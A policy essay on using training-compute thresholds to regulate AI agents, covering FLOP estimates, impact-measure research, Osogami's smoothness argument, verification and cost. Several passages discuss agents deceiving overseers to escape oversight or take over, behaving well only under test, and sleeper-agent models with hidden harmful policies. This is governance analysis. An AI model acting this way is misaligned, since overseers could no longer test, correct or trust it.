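# Compute Thresholds as a Criterion for Regulating Advanced AI Agents in Open-Ended Environments

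## Compute, thresholds and agents: the basic ideas

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a rule applies to an AI system. The European Union's AI Act and laws in California and New York contain such thresholds, and all of them count the arithmetic operations used to train a model. Many AI systems now act as agents. They open websites, run code and change files over many steps, often without anyone watching each step, and no one can list in advance everything they will encounter. Can regulators still decide which agents to regulate by counting computation if they can't predict what those agents will encounter or do?

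Experts disagree about using compute to regulate AI agents. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, calls computation a "broadly applicable metric" for regulating agents but argues that it is inadequate for the most dangerous ones. Both claims depend on what the regulator would count.

### Counting operations

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that "compute" can mean either the hardware that AI runs on or the amount of calculation that the hardware performs. The thresholds discussed here concern the amount, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication or an addition. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, likens compute to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of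 ten, such as 10^26 FLOP, which is a 1 followed by 26 zeros.

A similar abbreviation, FLOP/s, stands for operations per second and describes how fast a chip works. FLOP relates to FLOP/s as distance relates to speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. A threshold on total operations treats a thousand A100s running for a week the same as one running for about nineteen years, because both perform the same number of operations.

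Training compute is the total number of operations that go into training a model. For language models there is a short formula for it:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, the words and pieces of words in the training text. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a model for writing code, derives the 6 as follows. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Training then needs a second pass, backwards through the model, to work out how each parameter should change to reduce the error. That pass takes about twice as many operations, because it computes one set of corrections for the parameters and another for the inputs to each layer. Adding 2N and 4N gives 6N operations per token, and multiplying by D gives the total. *Scaling Laws for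 Neural Language Models* (2020) had already used this estimate.

Take Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on roughly 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

Osogami rounds this to 4 × 10^25. Meta's paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives more exact figures of 15.6 trillion tokens and 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The formula ignores some operations, chiefly those in which the model compares each token with the tokens before it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, reports that a detailed count comes to 4.06 × 10^25, about 6% more than the formula gives. That difference hardly matters when thresholds are a factor of ten apart.

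One can also calculate the total from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieved. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of nearly 10^15 operations per second. At full speed, they would have needed about 27 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Training usually achieves 20% to 60% of the peak, according to Erben and colleagues, and at 40% the same work would take a little over two months. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) let developers use either method.

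A smaller model can use more training compute than a larger one. The worked examples that the European Commission attached to those guidelines include a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained with 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, and one with 600 million parameters, trained with 1.3 × 10^23. The smaller model took more computation because its developer trained it on eleven times as much text. "Mixture-of-experts" models use only some of their parameters for any given token, so for these models N is the number of active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, follows that convention in comparing open models. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of an international review of the evidence.

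Inference compute is the compute a model uses when it runs after training, including any reasoning, searching and acting. Inference needs no backward pass, so it takes about 2N FLOP per token, where N is again the number of active parameters. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is 8.1 × 10^11 FLOP per token. A thousand-token reply takes about 8 × 10^14 FLOP, which one H100 at peak speed can do in under a second. An agent that processes a million tokens on a long task uses a thousand times more, still a tiny fraction of the compute used in training.

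Across many users, the total compute used to run a model can exceed the compute used to train it. Dividing 6ND by 2N gives 3D, so this happens once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 47 trillion tokens. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* estimates that the compute used to run widely used systems will eventually exceed their training compute by several orders of magnitude.

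The two quantities therefore differ as targets for regulation. Training compute is a single total that the developer can record once training ends. Inference compute depends on how the model is used, and the same model may use a thousand tokens on a problem one day and ten million the next. The 2N figure is also a little low for agents because it omits the compute used to attend to earlier text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* treats this compute as minor only while that text is short relative to the model's internal dimensions, and an agent that has been working for hours may have a very long record of its own steps.

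### Agents and open-ended environments

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook definition of an agent, which Osogami adopts, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it. This includes a thermostat, and a law that used the definition would cover many household appliances. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compare seven definitions from computer science and settle on a narrower one that requires complex goal-directed action in more than one domain and limited outside control. In this report, an AI agent is an AI system that observes its surroundings and takes a series of actions towards a goal. Agents differ in how much they do without human direction. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade them on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, none of which is an amount of computation.

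Developers typically build an agent by wrapping a language model in software that lets it call tools, store notes and carry on to the next step. Sexton, who calls this software a "harness", says that rules written for models will not cover the agentic systems built on them. That goes a bit far, since a model above a compute threshold stays above it whatever software is added. But he is right that the harness matters separately, because giving a model a web browser can add nothing to its training compute and still change a good deal about what it can do.

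What an agent can do depends in turn on its environment. Grid worlds, small artificial settings that researchers use for experiments, are at one extreme. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of them for studying safety problems. No grid is larger than ten cells by ten, and the agent can move only left, right, up or down. In one of these worlds, a box stands between the agent and its goal. The agent can push the box but not pull it, so a box that ends up in a corner stays there.

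*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reuses this world on a six-by-six grid. The agent and the box can occupy at most 36 × 35 = 1,260 arrangements, and fewer when there are walls, so a person could list them all by hand. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one for every step. If it pushes the box straight down into the corner, its visible score is 45. A hidden safety score, which the agent never sees, deducts ten points for the stuck box, leaving 35. Pushing the box sideways takes two more steps and gives 43 on both scores. The designers could write that penalty because they knew every arrangement that could occur and which ones were bad.

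An open-ended environment is one whose possible states nobody can list in advance or fully observe. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, operates in such an environment. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a system with a remote web browser, a terminal for running code with limited network access, and connections to outside applications such as Google Drive. Its environment includes the contents of the user's files and the websites it opens, which other people can change at any moment. The agent can't observe all of this, since it sees one page at a time and may never learn how a message affected the person who received it.

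The ten-point penalty has no obvious counterpart here. Osogami likewise objects that existing measures of an agent's side effects require someone to observe the state of the world, which largely confines them to simple settings. Counting operations requires no such observation, which is the main reason compute appeals to people who have to write rules for agents.

### From compute to capability to risk

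Regulators count operations as a proxy for risk, meaning a quantity they can measure in its place. Every compute rule assumes that more computation makes a system more capable and that a more capable system poses more risk. Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, divide the first assumption in two. Training compute correlates with loss, which is the size of a model's errors in predicting text, and loss correlates with capability, which is what the model can do. They say that none of the correlations is perfect and that compute is therefore a "very crude proxy for risk".

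Imperfect correlations compound quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three correlations were 0.8, which would be high, and that each quantity depended linearly on only the one before it. The correlation between compute and risk would then be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5, and compute would account for about a quarter of the variation in risk. Compute could still be useful for deciding which systems to examine first, but it would be a poor basis for judging any particular system.

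Either link can fail on its own. The link from compute to capability weakens when developers find methods that reach the same capability with less compute, known as algorithmic progress, or when they improve a model with little extra compute after the main training run. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such later improvements can match a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Even when methods stay the same, abilities may improve abruptly as compute grows. Early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could barely do arithmetic, but *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that performance rose well above chance at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

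Even if training compute predicts capability perfectly, equally capable agents can pose different risks. Suppose two agents are built on the same model. One drafts payment instructions for an accountant to check, and the other has the company's bank login and sends the payments itself. They have the same training compute and the same relevant skills, but only the second can empty the account overnight. Heim and Koessler name other factors that change risk without any change in the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society copes with attacks and failures. A regulator can lower the threshold in response to algorithmic progress, but no compute threshold would separate the two payment agents, because their training compute is identical.

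Writers on compute thresholds use "risk" to refer to different kinds of disaster. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a very large scale. California's law sets the bar at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or an irreversible global catastrophe. Society could recover from an event far above California's bar, investigate it and rewrite the rules. That may not be possible after an existential catastrophe, and Osogami adds that testing for one in the real world would itself be dangerous. His argument concerns existential risk, so a threshold he finds inadequate might still work reasonably well against lesser harms.

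Regulators can use a compute threshold as a filter or as a ceiling. A filter selects systems for closer scrutiny without judging them dangerous, and Heim and Koessler recommend this use. A ceiling is a limit on computation that developers may not exceed. Cohen and colleagues want regulators to forbid sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and Osogami reads their proposal as pointing towards a ceiling, since training compute is the only specific criterion they suggest. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold would spend some time and money on tests under a filter, but would not be allowed to train the model under a ceiling. Neither use would catch a dangerous agent trained with less compute than the threshold.

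## The argument that compute requires little knowledge of the environment

A regulator can count the operations that went into an agent without knowing which websites it will open or whom it will email. Osogami explains in detail why that might matter, although he ends by rejecting compute as a sufficient criterion for advanced agents. Set out as premises, the argument goes like this:

1. Safety methods that judge an agent's actions by their effects need someone to observe the state of the environment.
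2. Nobody can fully observe the state of an open-ended environment.
3. Nobody can list everything that might cause a global catastrophe, so watching a few chosen features of the environment is no substitute.
4. A criterion for existential risk from agents must therefore assume little about the environment.
5. The amount of computation is a criterion of that kind.

Osogami would rather count the actions an agent takes without human intervention, which also requires little knowledge of the environment. But for existential risks, he writes, "we currently lack better evaluation methods than training compute".

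Even if all the premises are true, they only make compute a candidate criterion for regulation. Counting the letters in a model's name also requires no knowledge of the environment, but the count would be a poor criterion because it is unrelated to danger. Anyone who wants to regulate by compute must also show that danger increases with compute, or at least that a small increase in compute can't lead to a large increase in danger.

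### Judging actions by their effects

Some researchers have tried to make agents safer by penalising them for changing the world. The penalty is based on an impact measure, which is a number for how much an action changes the world. In their review of this work, *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) say that an agent needs a default world for comparison, a way to score the difference, and a model that predicts the effects of its actions.

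The default world is already hard to choose. If it is the world as it stood when the agent started, the agent has a reason to undo changes that other people make. If it is the world in which the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own good work. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent that earns a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. After collecting the reward, the agent puts the vase back, because in the default world the vase would have broken. Another option is to compare each action with doing nothing from then on, but a self-driving car that does nothing as it enters a bend will crash.

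Two ways of scoring the difference recur in this literature. Attainable utility rests on the idea that a high-impact action makes many goals easier or harder to reach. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, write the agent's penalised reward as

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/n) × Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

Here s is the current state, a is the action and R is the reward for the agent's actual task. The designer picks n other goals, which can be arbitrary. Q_i(s, a) is how well the agent could do on goal i after taking the action, Q_i(s, ∅) is how well it could do after waiting a step instead, and λ sets the severity of the penalty. For the agent that can push a box but not pull it, suppose the only other goal is to have the box in the middle of the room, and the agent could score 0.9 on that goal after waiting. If it pushes the box against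 a wall instead, it can never get behind the box to push it back, so the score drops to 0 for good and the penalty is 0.9λ. A push across open floor might lower the score only to 0.85, for a penalty of 0.05λ.

Relative reachability scores an action by the states it puts out of reach. On an empty six-by-six grid, the agent can reach all 1,260 arrangements of itself and the box while the box is away from the walls. Once it pushes the box against a wall, it can only slide the box along that wall, which leaves 210 arrangements and cuts off 1,050. Pushing the box into a corner leaves 35, one for each square where the agent might stand, and cuts off another 175.

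Both measures take the state as an input. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) describes the general form as a penalty that depends on how far the resulting state is from a baseline state. Relative reachability also compares states with one another. Doing this naively requires comparing about 1.6 million pairs on the small grid and 10^18 pairs in a world with a billion states.

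Someone has to estimate the state of the environment, which is less demanding than observing it. Naiff and Goel describe a proposal to summarise the world in billions of features, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange, and to have the agent keep each one close to the value it would have had without the agent. Nobody would need to measure these features if the agent could estimate them well enough. But the regulator would then rely on estimates from the agent it is examining, and Naiff and Goel have to assume that the agent doesn't tamper with them.

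### A test in a larger world

Before Osogami, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) raised a similar doubt about impact measures outside simple settings. In *SafeLife 1.0*, they wrote that attainable utility and relative reachability needed further research before anyone could apply them to environments with large, changing state spaces. They offered such an environment as a test, and Turner and colleagues used it a year later.

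SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. It has billions of possible states, compared with dozens in the earlier test worlds. The agent moves, creates and destroys cells, and earns rewards for tasks such as building grey patterns in blue areas. The grid also contains green patterns that have no effect on the reward, so the researchers measured side effects by the damage to green cells.

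Turner and colleagues didn't list the states or tell the agent to protect anything green. The agent moved at random for the first 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into a single number. Making that number high became the one extra goal. The agent spent the next million steps learning how well it could achieve this goal, then trained on its real task for the last 3.9 million with the penalty in force. The researchers gave one of the tasks an extra million steps. They compared the result with an ordinary agent trained only on the task.

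| Task | Side effects, as a share of the ordinary agent's | Reward, compared with the ordinary agent's |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

The results were mixed. A cruder penalty on any difference from the starting state protected the green cells better in the second and fourth tasks. But where new cells appeared at random, the agent under this penalty wandered and usually earned nothing. The attainable-utility agent stopped moving when λ was set too high.

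Still, the experiment refutes a strong version of the premise about observation, because it shows that an impact measure can reduce side effects in a world whose states nobody has listed. The researchers did need a good view of that world, though. At every step the agent saw a window of 25 by 25 cells centred on itself. To score the side effects, the researchers compared the green cells at the end with those in the same world run without the agent. Nobody could make that comparison for an agent on the internet, because the internet cannot be rerun without it. Turner and colleagues noted that the method remained untested in partially observable environments, and five years later Osogami found little research on impact measures under those conditions.

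How much of an agent's environment can be observed depends partly on how people build that environment. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) scores the side effects of language-model agents on 201 email, calendar and ticketing tasks, using a record of each run and a fixed test of what the user authorised. Of 2,211 runs with 11 models, 15.2% included an unauthorised action, such as writing to the wrong object, as did 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. This scoring works because the designers decided in advance what each task permitted. It can show that an agent emailed the wrong person, but not what that person did next.

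Outside such a test, an agent may not see the results of its own actions. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites a finding by Li that frontier agents repeated an action in 56% to 74% of episodes where the outcome of the first attempt was still pending or the request had arrived twice. An agent that does this could easily pay an invoice twice.

Newer methods don't need a full view of the environment, but they still need some information about what happens in it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the attainable-utility penalty to language-model agents, but its method learns how cautious to be from losses observed after the agent has acted, so it can't protect against a loss that nobody survives. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) evaluates agents from records of their runs, without choosing a goal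 for them in advance, and acknowledges that collecting such records in realistic settings can raise privacy concerns. Counting training operations avoids both problems because it requires neither observed losses nor records of the agent's runs.

### Listing the causes of a catastrophe

Osogami argues that nobody can say which features of the environment would reliably warn of a global catastrophe, because nobody can identify every possible cause of one. On this view, a regulator that can't monitor everything also has no reliable way to choose a few important things to monitor, such as orders for dangerous pathogens or commands to the power grid. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) likewise finds no consensus on how exactly such risks arise. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) groups the main sources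 of risk into four categories, including malicious use and competitive races, but a regulator can't work out what to monitor from a category as broad as malicious use.

The premise is right about complete lists, but partial lists are still useful. Osogami relies on one when he asks designers to make obviously dangerous actions, such as launching a nuclear weapon, unavailable to an agent. A partial list is not enough to show that an agent is safe, however, because the agent may cause harm in a way that nobody has thought of.

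The best argument for compute thresholds is that they require little knowledge of the environment. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* predicts that more capable models will have dangerous capabilities that no one has yet observed in existing ones. A rule that names specific dangers can't cover those no one has thought of, whereas a compute threshold applies from the start to a model with an unforeseen ability, provided the model took enough compute to train.

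Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) say in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* that disagreement among experts can prompt policymakers to look for ways of producing evidence faster. Researchers can't wait for extinction to gather evidence on it, but they can study steps that might lead there, such as whether agents hide what they can do. This weakens the argument that regulators should use a criterion that assumes little because they know little. Ignorance is a reason to start with such a criterion, but regulators who learn more about how agents cause harm have a reason to add others.

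### Agents that may behave well under test

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, argue for limits on resources for a different reason, which would apply even if regulators could observe the environment completely. Their concern is long-term planning agents, which choose between plans according to how well each serves a goal over a long period. The main example is a reinforcement learning agent, which receives rewards for doing well and learns to get more of them. If people might someday withhold the reward, Cohen and colleagues argue, a sufficiently advanced agent has a strong incentive to deceive them and escape their oversight.

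Michael Cohen spelled out the assumptions behind this on the Center for AI Policy's podcast in September 2024. The agent must form hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do, and gather information when the benefits outweigh the downsides. It must not rule out that interfering with the source of its reward would benefit it, and experimenting with this must not have too great a downside. It must also have some way to take over. One can dispute any of these assumptions, and Cohen grants that some long-term planning agents would in theory be "not only benign but magnificent", but says nobody knows how to make sure of getting one.

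He argues that testing doesn't settle the matter. A tester can't give the agent a real chance to escape, because it might succeed. A simulated chance is informative only if the agent mistakes the simulation for the real world, since an agent that recognises the test has every reason to pass it. Years of papers could show the technique working on the best agents available without showing that it would work on the first agent that sees through it.

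Cohen and colleagues conclude that regulators should bar developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them. They also propose mandatory reporting. On the podcast, Cohen called FLOP a "rough" and "crude" way to draw the line. He suggested that one might be confident about systems below "10 to the 20 something", then said it might be 10 to the 30 something. Depending on the exponent, such a line could fall below most large models of the time or far above all of them. He accepted that a ban would also stop some harmless agents.

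The case for measuring resources is strong if agents can recognise when they are being tested, since the amount of compute a developer uses doesn't depend on what the agent knows. But the proposal doesn't rely on compute alone. Cohen would exempt systems that purely imitate human behaviour, however capable they are, and he wants regulators to estimate both the training methods and the resources that a dangerous agent would require. The agent's design determines whether the rule applies, and compute is then a rough guide to whether the agent is capable enough to forbid.

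### Osogami's formal version

Osogami also gives a mathematical account of when a compute limit would work. Let z be an AI system, and let g0 be an unknown function such that g0(z) is zero or less when the existential risk from z is low enough to accept, and above zero when it isn't. Nobody can calculate g0. The regulator instead chooses a distance d between systems and assumes that g0 changes no faster than the distance does:

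|g0(z) − g0(z′)| ≤ d(z, z′)

Mathematicians call such a function 1-Lipschitz. In plainer terms it is a smoothness assumption, which says that similar systems carry similar risks. The regulator also needs a margin, ε, and a set of systems that are safe with that margin to spare, so that g0(z0) ≤ −ε for every system z0 in the set. Now take a new system z that lies within a distance ε of one of them. Then

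g0(z) ≤ g0(z0) + d(z, z0) ≤ −ε + ε = 0

and the new system is acceptable. The regulator has reached this result without observing the environment at all.

In Osogami's example, all models trained with up to 10^24 FLOP belong to the safe set, the distance is the difference in log10 of training compute, and ε is 1. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP is at distance 1 from the safe set, so the regulator can allow models trained with up to 10^25 FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, is at distance 1.58, so the regulator could not allow it yet.

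The size of that step depends on how steeply risk rises with compute, which nobody has measured. If g0 could rise by two units for every tenfold increase in compute, the distance would have to be twice the difference in logarithms, and the same margin would allow models only up to about 3.2 × 10^24.

It is also hard to know which systems belong in the safe set. Osogami suggests that a system might qualify if it shows no symptoms of unacceptable behaviour for some period, and he thinks that existing language models up to 10^24 FLOP might pass. But a clean record is at best evidence that g0 is no more than zero, whereas the example requires a safety margin, with g0 no more than −1.

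Osogami allows the safe set to grow. Developers could use models at 10^25 FLOP for a period and add them to the set if their behaviour justified it, which would permit models at 10^26. Repeating the step would permit models at 10^27, and the formula sets no upper limit, so any restraint has to come from what people learn at each step.

Before the step to 10^26, a trial at 10^25 would show only that those models had behaved acceptably while people were watching. Osogami himself warns that advanced agents may recognise a test and behave harmlessly during it, or behave harmlessly until a set date, when they are already in use. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the models at 10^25 are dangerous, and a 10% chance that dangerous models would get through the trial unnoticed. A clean trial then lowers the chance that the models are dangerous to about 0.5%. If dangerous models would always behave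 well during the trial, a clean result leaves that chance at 5%.

*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, describes "sleeper agents", models that appear well behaved in training but follow a hidden harmful policy once in use. It reports that this behaviour often persists through safety training. Researchers built this behaviour into the models deliberately, so the result doesn't show how often it would arise by accident. But models probably get better at telling a test from real use as compute increases, as they do at other skills. If so, good behaviour in tests will be the weakest evidence of safety for the largest models.

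Records of real use are better evidence than laboratory trials because at least some of the opportunities for harm are real. But an agent that would seize control of infrastructure if it could may never have had the chance. Regulators could ask for other evidence, such as an examination of the model's internal workings. That might well help, but Osogami was looking for measures that require minimal knowledge of both the agents and their environments.

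### What the smoothness assumption takes for granted

If distance depends on compute alone, two systems that each took 10^25 FLOP to train are at distance zero from each other. The smoothness assumption then implies that |g0(z) − g0(z′)| ≤ 0, so g0 has the same value for both and they are exactly equally safe. A regulator who wanted to use compute as a proxy for risk has therefore assumed that nothing except compute affects risk.

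Taken literally, this argument is false. The two payment agents run on the same model, but only one has the bank login. The user matters too. The Washington think tank CSIS points out in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* that one model can create very different levels of risk when used by a novice and by a state-led weapons programme. On the Center for AI Policy's podcast, Cohen describes an agent he once proposed that works in a sealed room and cares only about the reward it receives before the door opens. He thinks it would have no reason to take over the world outside, while a long-term planner with the same training compute might.

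Heim and Koessler are more careful, saying that compute relates directly to capabilities and potential risks "for a given model architecture and training algorithm". Under that condition, smoothness is a fair approximation for a family of similar models. Osogami agrees that smoothness may hold for language models of the standard design, but says it suits reasoning and planning agents less well because they depend heavily on inference compute. However, the rule in his example allows every system up to 10^25 FLOP, whatever its design, so it omits the condition that made smoothness plausible.

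The assumption can also be read more weakly. Let G(c) be the g0 of the most dangerous system that anyone could build with compute c, and suppose only that G changes slowly as c grows. Two systems with equal compute can then carry very different risks. The example still works, because if the worst system at 10^24 FLOP has a g0 of −1 or less, the worst at 10^25 has a g0 of zero or less. Every other system at that level is at least as safe. Osogami's wording fits this reading, since he starts by supposing that any agent built with up to a certain amount of compute is safe by a margin.

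It is then hard to find enough evidence that G(10^24) is −1 or less, because the claim covers every system that anyone could build with 10^24 FLOP, using any data, training method, tools and permissions. Observed models are a small sample of these systems, and developers chose them mostly because they were useful. Some of the others depend on methods that nobody has invented yet. Heim and Koessler estimate that improvements after the main training run can be worth up to twenty times the training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and improved twentyfold would match one trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the limit in the example. Its developer could make that improvement after regulators had put the model in the safe set.

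Regulators could restrict G to methods known today. Observation would then be more likely to support the claim, but G could jump whenever somebody published a new method, even with no change in compute. Regulators would have to notice each jump and lower the threshold before developers used the new method. More compute can also cause jumps, as it did with GPT-3's arithmetic. If a dangerous ability appeared just as abruptly between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, the worst case could rise by more than the margin allows.

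One repair is to include differences in training methods, tools and permissions in the distance between two systems, which makes smoothness much more plausible. But the regulator must then decide how many powers of ten of compute a bank login is equivalent to, and that depends on how much money is in the account and who else is checking it, which are facts about the environment.

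## What makes training compute practical to regulate by

A regulator who counts only training operations doesn't have to judge how much an agent's access to something like a bank login should matter. Heim and Koessler and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* both argue at length that compute is practical to regulate by, though they aren't independent opinions, since Lennart Heim co-wrote both. Each lists six advantages. The first, that compute tracks capability and risk, depends on technical evidence about how AI develops. The other five are practical. Developers can count operations, estimate them before training and let outsiders check the total afterwards. Unless developers find better methods, they can't cut the total much without making the model worse. And because large totals are expensive, a high threshold doesn't affect small developers.

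Heim and Koessler were writing about models when they described these advantages. They define a model as its weights (the trained parameters) and source code, and call anything beyond that, including calls to other models, a system. An agent is a system by this definition, so the advantages may not apply to agents.

### Counting the operations

Training compute is a single number that can be compared across hardware. The quality of training data has no agreed unit, and capability tests go out of date quickly. However, *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* finds no industry standard for measuring and reporting compute, and legal definitions differ. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, counted both integer and floating-point operations, while the EU's AI Act counts only floating-point operations. Heim and Koessler prefer the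 order's broader wording in case training moves to another kind of arithmetic.

The choice of which training stages to count matters more. The introductory text of the AI Act includes fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) and the making of artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the large first run. They point out that many companies may fine-tune the same model, each several times, and that recounting each time would be a nuisance. Recounting would also change the total little. In the cases they knew, fine-tuning usually added about 1% and, with one exception, at most about 14%. The exception was Swift, a small robotics model whose fine-tuning took about twice as much compute as its pre-training.

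Those figures date from 2024, and the case for ignoring later training is weaker for agents. After pre-training, developers often teach a model to use tools and finish long tasks, so counting only pre-training compute can leave out the training that makes the model a good agent.

If an agent runs on a single model, the regulator can use that model's training compute. If an agent passes work between four models, each trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, none of them reaches a threshold of 10^26, although together they took 1.6 × 10^26. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites warnings that developers might combine smaller models this way to stay under a threshold. Adding up the totals isn't obviously right either, since four similar models don't contain four times as much knowledge as one. A regulator would need a separate rule for such cases.

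### Estimating the total before training

Developers choose the size of a model and the amount of training text in advance, so they can calculate the training compute before they start. They already have reason to calculate it accurately, because a large run ties up tens of thousands of chips. A regulator can therefore ask during training for precautions such as protecting the weights from theft, before there are users to count or a finished model to test.

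The early estimate of training compute covers only the model. When training starts, nobody may know which tools or accounts the model will be given, and another company may build the agent a year after release. A regulator would learn that a powerful model was coming, but not that someone planned to let it make payments.

### Checking the total afterwards

Cloud companies bill customers by the chip-hour, which is one chip running for one hour. Their records let a regulator estimate how many operations a customer's chips performed without seeing the model's design or its training data. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Then 10^26 FLOP takes

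10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours

The cloud company knows how many hours the developer used the chips, but not how efficiently. Training usually achieves 20% to 60% of a chip's peak speed, so a bill for 69 million H100-hours could mean anything from about 5 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the threshold were 10^26, the regulator couldn't tell from the bill alone whether the developer had crossed it. It would also need the developer's records, or chips that report their use, which some researchers have proposed.

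Developers could try to hide a training run by outsourcing parts of it, or move it to a country with weaker rules. A company that owns its data centres has no cloud bill to inspect. Transformer's autumn 2024 article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that secret training is implausible, because a company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars and lie to the government, with a good chance of getting caught. This argument is persuasive for a company with investors and staff who might talk, but less so for a laboratory that a government runs in secret.

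To apply a compute threshold to an agent, a regulator must first find out which model the agent runs on, and the operator may not want to say. Once the regulator knows, the model's training compute is as easy to check as any other model's. But that figure won't show whether anyone is using the model as an agent or how many copies are running.

### What a large run costs

At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the 69 million chip-hours for a run of 10^26 FLOP cost about $140 million. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs a tenth as many chip-hours and costs about $14 million. On the 16,384 chips that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, the larger run would last about six months.

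The assumed speed is about 40% of an H100's peak, which is reasonable. At 20% of the peak, the larger run would cost about $280 million, and at 60%, about $93 million. Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^26 operations would cost only $70 million, but they assumed a price of $1.80 per H100-hour, which they called rather optimistic. Their total also implies about 7 × 10^14 useful operations per second, which is optimistic.

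The assumed price is too low for late 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that customers were paying $2.74 for an H100-hour in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. At $2.74, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $190 million. The cloud provider Nebius raised its H100 price to $4.50 an hour on 1 October, according to 钛媒体's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*. At that price, the same run costs about $312 million.

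Newer chips do more work per hour but cost more. Nebius rents the B200, the successor to the H100 generation, for $8.50 an hour, 1.9 times its H100 price. If a B200 did two and a half times as much useful work per hour as an H100, 10^26 FLOP would take 28 million chip-hours and cost about $236 million. For a developer renting at market prices, $200 million to $300 million is probably a better estimate than $140 million. A large customer with a long contract would pay less. These figures exclude salaries and failed experiments.

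A threshold of 10^26 spares startups and university groups. A threshold of 10^25 is less selective, because a well-funded startup can afford the $20 million or $30 million that such a training run costs. Heim and Koessler expected more developers to cross any fixed threshold over time, since the computation a dollar buys had been doubling about every two years. Recent rental prices haven't followed that pattern. In *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, Sarı finds that the median advertised price of a group of chips released between 2020 and 2023, which includes the H100, rose from $1.35 an hour in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026.

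Companies that build agents on other people's models may do no training at all, so a compute threshold exempts nearly all of them, whatever their agents do. This benefits a two-person company offering a travel-booking assistant. But the company that builds an agent often decides what the agent is allowed to access, and a rule based on training compute puts the duties on the model's developer instead. Heim and Koessler accept this and want separate rules for how people apply AI, where they say compute thresholds will usually make no sense.

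### Why start with a cheap test

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a compute threshold. He asked whether regulators should instead evaluate a system's "actual risks", regardless of its training compute. Transformer replied that somebody must still decide which systems to evaluate. Tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping an amateur build a biological weapon, take time and money. If every new model needed them, only the largest companies could easily afford to comply, and most of the tests would be run on models that gave no reason for concern.

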